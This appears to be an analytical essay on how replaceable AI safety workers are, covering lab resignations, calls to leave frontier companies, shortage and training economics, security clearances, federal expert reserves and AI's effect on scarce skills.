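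It is unclear who took over Coxon's research, or how soon. Anthropic pays its staff more than $1 million a year on average, so it could probably find another capable researcher quickly. A successor would at first lack Coxon's knowledge of earlier experiments, but colleagues who had worked on them could supply much of it. The gap in the work probably lasted months at most.

Coxon worked on training models, not on safety, which reverses the usual argument about replaceability. If the work makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, an employee who is hard to replace does more good by leaving than one who is easy to replace. Suppose the job does 100 units of harm a year with its present holder, 80 with a replacement and 20 if it is empty. Leaving prevents 20 units of harm a year if a replacement is ready, and 80 if the company never finds one.

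The resignation probably had more effect through publicity than through any delay to research. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, and two senior safety researchers who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of it. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Coxon also told Axios that the resignation came two months before any Anthropic equity would have vested, so Coxon no longer stood to gain from a higher company valuation.

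A successor can take over the experiments but would risk the job by giving this kind of testimony. Several researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings in previous years, though, and more than 1,300 employees had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development. It seems to have been new for serving colleagues to agree publicly, and they might have spoken up later without Coxon.

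David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, according to Digital Market Reports. It is unclear who now does this work. Robinson's job probably depended more on knowledge of one company than Coxon's did. Whoever does it has to know which team ran each test, who could spot a mistake in the results and what the company promised in earlier reports. Even an excellent technical writer from outside would take time to learn this, and OpenAI cannot easily delay a report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI may have lost very little if a deputy had worked on previous reports. If Robinson was the only person who could persuade reluctant teams to disclose bad results, the next report might come out on time but reveal less.

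### Yoshua Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff to leave the companies that build the most capable AI models. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) acknowledges that staff have real reasons to stay, including far more information and resources than outsiders have. But it argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

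Bengio also had jobs in mind for the people who left. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025, is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work when Bengio wrote that it and similar organisations lacked time and people. His statement is direct evidence of demand outside the companies, although he was recruiting.

The call can make sense whether or not a company can easily replace its safety researchers. If it can, it loses little when one leaves, and LawZero gains whatever that researcher adds there. If it cannot, some of its safety work stops, but Bengio seems to think this work does less good than its supporters believe. The argument fails if the company's safety work is valuable and nobody else could do it as well. The argument is also weaker if the outside organisation already has a good candidate for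 the job.

Halberstadt (2026) made the opposite case in November in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, without mentioning Bengio. Halberstadt argued that plenty of talented engineers want to work at companies such as Anthropic, so if a safety-minded person refuses or leaves an alignment job (work on making models do what people intend), someone just as good will take it. In Halberstadt's view, the replacement will not care about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), so they will work on whatever helps release the current model, even if it would not help make much more powerful systems safe.

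A commenter objected that if replacements were just as good, safety-minded people should leave, since they could do something else without weakening the companies' teams. But the commenter thought alignment jobs sometimes stay empty or go to noticeably weaker candidates, partly because some people they knew in these jobs were unreliable or went through very unproductive periods. They also thought METR probably did more good per person than most company alignment teams, and could use only people who cared about the risk. Halberstadt replied that the post was for people whose alternative was an ordinary job outside safety, and that anyone with a better safety job should keep it.

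The effect of leaving a job depends heavily on what the replacement chooses to work on. In the earlier example of a researcher moving from a company to a nonprofit, the net gain was 60 a year because the company lost only 20. If the replacement is as skilled as the researcher but spends half as much time on work that matters for future systems, the company loses 50 and the net gain is 30. If the researcher leaves for an ordinary software job instead, no gain at the nonprofit offsets that loss, so the net loss is 50 a year.

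These figures cover only research. Halberstadt also argued that employees can influence a company's decisions from inside, and that resigning has more effect than refusing a job, especially if several people coordinate it. Halberstadt recommended that people announce in advance what would make them resign, so that friends can hold them to it. The commenter doubted that most alignment staff use their influence so assertively, although a few seemed to have a great deal.

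The argument extends to people whose skills are common. Scott Alexander opposed what he called "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that safety-minded companies and employees should stop whether or not their competitors do. According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alexander thought a global pause would be best but probably would not happen, and that if the race continues, it helps to have companies whose staff take the danger seriously. On this view, the scarce qualification is caring about the risk, and an engineer who has it may be hard to replace even if thousands of others can write the same code.

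Mowshowitz accepted that an extreme version of SURA could make things worse if the race continued, but he expected, with some uncertainty, that reasonable versions would help even then. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). His test is whether the world would be better if everyone behaved the same way. Under Alexander's plan, the companies that consider themselves most responsible race ahead to make AI safe before others catch up, but staff at any company can reason like this if they think their competitors are worse.

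Replaceability estimates have a similar weakness, because they usually assume that everyone else stays. Suppose a company employs 20 safety researchers and could find five suitable replacements. Each researcher would be right to think that the company would replace them if they alone left, but if all 20 left, 15 posts would stay empty. Jäger and Heining found that replacement costs rise with the rate of hiring, which suggests that each departure would cost the company more even before the replacements ran out. A public appeal like Bengio's could therefore have a much larger effect than the sum of the individual estimates. That effect would be good if the departures slowed a dangerous race, but bad if the company kept releasing models with fewer people checking them.

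## How long a shortage lasts, and whether to train for it

The earlier calculations counted the people qualified on the day a post opens. That works for a candidate who already has the qualification, but someone deciding whether to spend two years gaining it needs to know how many rivals and posts there will be in two years. In the three-year job used before, a candidate with ten qualified rivals has an expected contribution of 168. If 50 more people start the same course this autumn and all finish, the candidate will have 60 rivals, and the expected contribution will fall to 68.

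### The cobweb model

The economist Richard Freeman argued in the 1970s that a shortage in a profession with long training can turn into a glut. His *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976) applied to engineers an idea that economists had first used for farmers, who decide what to plant long before they know the price at harvest. Students choosing a degree can likewise see today's pay, but they will earn whatever employers offer when they graduate.

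The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) explains the steps of a shortage using NASA, whose creation in 1958 suddenly raised the demand for engineers. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 engineers earn $100,000 each, and employers then want 360 more at that pay. Each extra $1,000 of pay makes employers want ten fewer engineers and attracts eight more people into the profession, who take four years to train.

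For four years there are still only 1,000 engineers, so pay rises to $136,000 and employers complain of a shortage. The high pay attracts 288 more people. When they graduate, employers will hire all 1,288 engineers only if pay falls to about $107,000, so students who enrolled because of the $136,000 salaries start work earning a fifth less than that. The low pay then puts off the next group, the number of engineers falls to about 1,058 and pay rises to $130,000. The swings get smaller and pay eventually settles at $120,000. The swings would grow instead if workers responded to pay more strongly than employers did.

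Engineering enrolment follows pay. *Engineering undergraduate enrollment and the engineering labor market* (1988), a Virginia Tech thesis, repeated Freeman's analysis for 1948 to 1972 and extended it to 1986. The model tracked enrolment closely, and the most important influences were research spending and engineers' starting salaries relative to other graduates' earnings. Veterinary enrolment has also risen and fallen. *Human Capital Investments Among Veterinarians* (Smith, Seaman and Adamov, 2021) reports that new veterinary students rose from 0.20% of that year's bachelor's graduates in 1950 to 0.32% in 1955, then fell to 0.17% by 1970. Vets' starting salaries fell in real terms from 1978 to 1986, after several years of large intakes, although weaker demand could also explain the fall.

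Economists disagree about whether students are as short-sighted as the model assumes. Enrolment would also follow pay if students sensibly expected high pay to last for a while. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model of students who look ahead to future demand fits the American engineering data reasonably well. Smith and colleagues reviewed studies on both sides, covering doctors, accountants and teachers among others, and thought that some students probably look ahead but many still give too much weight to current conditions.

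80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* (2015) advises people choosing a profession to average its pay over many years. AI safety doesn't have a long enough pay history for this. Its newcomers also respond less to pay than to employers and career advisers who describe what the field lacks. This advice can also draw in too many people if hundreds read the same list of shortages and retrain. Such a list can go out of date quickly. MATS found that a lack of supervisors became employers' main complaint between 2024 and late 2025.

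Long training makes the swings slower, and immigration can shorten them. The National Academy of Engineering notes that since the US expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, the number of engineers has been able to adjust within about a year. Workers on these visas can't fill a government post restricted to citizens, so a shortage there should last longer than a nonprofit's shortage of people with the same skills.

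### How long each qualification takes

| Qualification | Rough time to gain it | What can shorten the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Basic AI safety knowledge, for a professional from another field | Weeks to a year | Individual teaching |
| Top Secret clearance | About eight months, or a year or more with a polygraph | Vetting before a post opens |
| US citizenship | Usually five years of permanent residence, after the wait to become a resident | Marriage to a citizen, which cuts five years to three |
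| Management experience | Two to five years for a research manager, perhaps ten to have led 30 people | Hiring from other industries |
| Research seniority | About five years for a doctorate, then several more | Hiring from ordinary machine learning |

The figures for management and research are rough estimates of how long one person needs to qualify, which can be very different from how long the shortage will last. Research seniority takes about a decade to gain, but thousands of people already have it and work on other things, so a large rise in pay or public concern could bring some of them into safety within months. Management experience is even more common. These shortages could therefore end well before someone who starts training today is ready.

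A clearance takes less time but requires a sponsor. The practical way to get one is to take a more common job that requires clearance, such as ordinary cybersecurity work for a defence contractor, and then move to AI. The person gives up little, because they are paid and useful while they wait. Someone who will become a citizen anyway also loses almost nothing by applying as soon as they qualify, but moving to another country for ten years to become eligible for a particular post would be an extreme gamble.

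### Pay, requirements and training programmes

Higher pay brings in qualified people who would otherwise turn the job down, but the federal government has limited room to raise it. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) puts the top of the ordinary federal pay scale at $195,200 and the normal limit on total pay, including bonuses, at $250,600. Ordinary bonuses can therefore raise an agency's best offer by up to 28%, to half of METR's top salary. Agencies can pay more for critical posts under an exception, and Mahmood wants Congress to let them hire a few AI experts outside the usual pay limits.

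Employers can also end a shortage suddenly by dropping a requirement. A draft of next year's US defence spending law would make the Department of War test the AI skills of key purchasing staff instead of accepting certificates as sufficient proof. If other employers did the same, someone who had spent two years getting a certificate would keep what they had learned but lose their advantage over self-taught applicants. Training for a skill the work needs is therefore safer than training for a credential an employer happens to ask for.

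Training programmes take longer to have an effect, and they cannot help if employers are slow to hire. The US Tech Force, which places technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, aimed to recruit about 1,000 people and received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to Mahmood. The programme uses a hiring route that avoids the usual process of about 100 days, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*. Even so, it had brought in only about 500 engineers by mid-November, according to *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026). Most of the 35,000 were probably not AI security experts, but a lack of interested engineers is unlikely to explain why the programme was at half its target.

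### A reserve of experts vetted in advance

The wait for a security clearance matters most in an emergency, so several organisations have proposed vetting experts before the government needs them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of cleared specialists from companies, universities and elsewhere whom agencies could call up in a crisis. It also suggested arranging contracts in advance so that an agency could activate them at once.

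In June 2026, the president ordered something similar. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts" to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. OPM could have met that deadline by starting to plan, without enrolling anyone, and it is unclear how far the work has got.

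Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, thinks the president's version is fragile because the reserve has no money of its own from Congress and no basis in law, so a later president could drop it. In *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?*, ARI calls for Congress to write a reserve of cleared experts into the annual defence law. Mahmood proposed a part-time version with $100 million for pay and clearances, in which members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies.

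A reserve would make its members easier to replace in an ordinary vacancy. The cleared candidate in the earlier example would more often add 60 over three years instead of 100, because more replacement hires would already be cleared. That would be good for the government even though each cleared person made less difference.

Joining the reserve would still be worthwhile for most qualified people, because they would have little to do until they were called up. They would help mainly in the first weeks of a crisis, when no amount of money could produce more cleared experts in time. But the reserve would not create new experts, and members' employers might need them in the same weeks. Members who own shares in an AI company would still face the conflict-of-interest law, so advance vetting should cover their finances as well as their access to secrets.

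### Horizon's rapid placements

Other schemes move experienced people into ordinary government jobs faster. In June, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places specialists in government, announced its AI Rapid Response Fellowship in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. It wanted people who could be useful from their first day in an executive branch office. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists the terms. Fellows typically needed two to six years of relevant experience and would earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more. Senior fellows typically needed 10 to 15 years and would earn at least $250,000. All had to be US citizens, and Horizon preferred people who held or had held a clearance.

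Applications closed on 22 July, and placements were to begin as soon as possible. There seems to be no public account yet of how many people Horizon has placed or where. Its ordinary fellowship is slower. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes part-time training from January to March 2027, then matching and placement until the summer.

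The rapid scheme accepts only people who already have the expertise, so it does not enlarge the qualified pool. It does raise the number who are available, which in the earlier calculations can matter as much as the size of the pool. If Horizon's pay and help with placement raised each of 27 rivals' chance of being available from 5% to 10%, the chance that an office finds nobody would fall from 25% to 6%. Horizon wrote that some agencies with important new tasks have at most a handful of staff working on AI, so one more expert can noticeably expand what the office does. Horizon was recruiting when it wrote this and had a reason to overstate the effect, but the claim is plausible for an office with two people.

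Horizon also noted that many of the relevant jobs need no clearance, including some at the Energy Department, the Treasury and CAISI, as CAISSI was then called. Instead of waiting a year for a job at an intelligence agency, a candidate might be able to do useful work now in an unclassified office, if one is hiring.

### What AI does to scarce skills

AI tools can end a shortage by letting less qualified people do the work, or make it worse by raising what the most qualified people can achieve. The managers MATS interviewed in late 2025 said senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors, because they noticed when AI-written code was badly designed and could correct it. Juniors often accepted such code, and colleagues later had to rewrite it. The managers expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste who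 could direct AI systems.

Studies of earlier tools found the opposite. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, reported on trials with nearly 5,000 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers who got an AI coding assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained more. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed about 5,000 customer support agents as their employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved most, while the best agents gained little speed and the quality of their work dropped slightly.

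In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. They were working on large projects they had known for years, so they already knew much of what the AI could offer. The result is out of date as a measure of what AI tools can do. METR's later data pointed towards a gain in speed, but METR considered the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to submit tasks they might have to do without AI.

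The type of tool probably explains part of the conflict. The support assistant spread the habits of the best support agents to everyone else, and early coding assistants completed a few lines at a time, which a beginner could check. By late 2025 AI agents were building whole features, and spotting a bad design in a whole feature takes experience. The evidence differs too, since the trials counted finished tasks and the managers judged the quality of the work. Neither source is a controlled comparison of senior and junior safety researchers, but the managers' account fits safety research better because an experiment can look finished and still be subtly wrong.

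Juniors who rely on AI may also take longer to become senior. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for those who could not. This was one short session, but it suggests that employers who give routine work to AI might worsen the future shortage of senior people.

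AI can raise or lower one person's contribution. In the three-year job with 27 rivals, the candidate's expected contribution is 105. If AI lets colleagues cover more of the vacancy, so that the empty post produces 60 a year instead of 20, the contribution falls to 75. If AI also doubles what a qualified person achieves, the candidate produces 200 a year and the replacement hire 160. The contribution then rises to 195, because leaving the post empty loses more output and the candidate's advantage over the replacement doubles.

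These effects may change within months. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Someone who chooses a doctorate to run routine safety experiments in 2032 is relying heavily on that growth slowing.

### Requirements that AI cannot meet

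Some requirements, most clearly citizenship rules, concern who does the work rather than how well they do it. AI can still reduce the number of people who must meet them. According to Horizon, the NSA and Cyber Command were studying how to run leading commercial models on the most highly classified systems. An agency that succeeds could have a model read thousands of secret documents without hiring thousands of cleared analysts, though it would still need a cleared person to act on the results.

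Someone also has to answer for the decision. NSPM-11 keeps commanders and heads of agencies responsible for how the national security services use AI. Companies and regulators similarly need someone they can hold accountable. A court can fine an audit firm and a professional body can expel an engineer, but neither penalty would have much effect on a model. Independence also matters, because outsiders would have good reason to doubt even correct results if a company's own model tested its next one.

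Trust depends on a person's history with other people. A legislator may accept an awkward conclusion from an adviser who has been right before and has something to lose by being wrong. The MATS interviewees expected this kind of work with people to become more important as AI takes over technical tasks.

People who meet these requirements will not necessarily be hard to replace. If a model can supply enough understanding of advanced AI, many more cleared officials could do jobs that now need a rare combination of qualifications. Candidates who are scarce because they have such a combination should consider which part AI is likely to supply. For a cleared AI expert, it may well be the expertise, which would leave them with a clearance that many others also have. A cleared official with an AI assistant would still lack the trust that some experts have from several agencies and companies.

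### Whether to acquire the qualification

A person can estimate the value of training for a scarce job as follows:

net gain = chance that a suitable post opens × chance that nobody else could fill it × what filling it adds − cost of training

Suppose an engineer adds 20 a year in their present safety job and would give up 40 by studying full-time for two years to qualify for a three-year post of the usual kind. If nobody else could fill the post, they would add 240 there, 180 more than the 60 they would add by staying in their present job for those three years. If somebody else could fill it, they would add 60, the same as by staying, so the training would gain nothing. Suppose also that there is an even chance that a suitable post opens when they finish, and that they return to their old job if it doesn't. The table also shows a six-month course, during which they would give up 10.

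| Rivals when training ends | Chance that none is available | Net gain from two years' training | Net gain from six months' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 37 | 67 |
| 10 | 60% | 14 | 44 |
| 27 | 25% | −17 | 13 |
| 60 | 5% | −36 | −6 |

Two years of study is worthwhile if there are no more than 15 rivals at the end, and six months if there are no more than 42. The higher limit favours the short course, but other people can also finish it in six months, so the pool of rivals may grow from 10 to 60 while the engineer is still looking for a post. A pool that takes two years to join can't grow that quickly unless the people are already training. The engineer can find out about most of them in advance by asking the main courses how many students they have and how many want the same kind of job.

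Multiplying the two chances is accurate only if they are unrelated. Government posts in particular tend to open together. Horizon pointed out that the Treasury went from a very limited role in AI policy to being one of the leading departments within six months. If several agencies hire at once, most rivals will have taken other jobs. With 27 rivals who each have a 2% chance of being available instead of 5%, the chance that nobody is available is 58%, and two years' training gains 12 instead of losing 17. So it can make sense to prepare for a surge that may never come, but only if the preparation takes little time and money, since surges are hard to predict.

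The chance that the shortage ends early also matters more the longer the training takes. If there is a 20% chance each year that higher pay, a dropped requirement or better AI ends the shortage, it has a 64% chance of lasting two years and an 11% chance of lasting ten. A shortage at one kind of employer can justify very few ten-year plans. Learning to lead research may still be worth ten years for other reasons, such as the useful research the person does throughout the training.

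The result also depends on what the person would otherwise do. An engineer who now writes advertising software gives up no safety work by studying, so their whole contribution in the new post counts. With 27 rivals, an even chance of a post is then worth about 53, although they still pay fees and lose salary. Two years of study could therefore be a good choice for them, even though it would be a mistake for the safety engineer. This is especially so if the qualification is useful to several employers, which makes a suitable post more likely to open.
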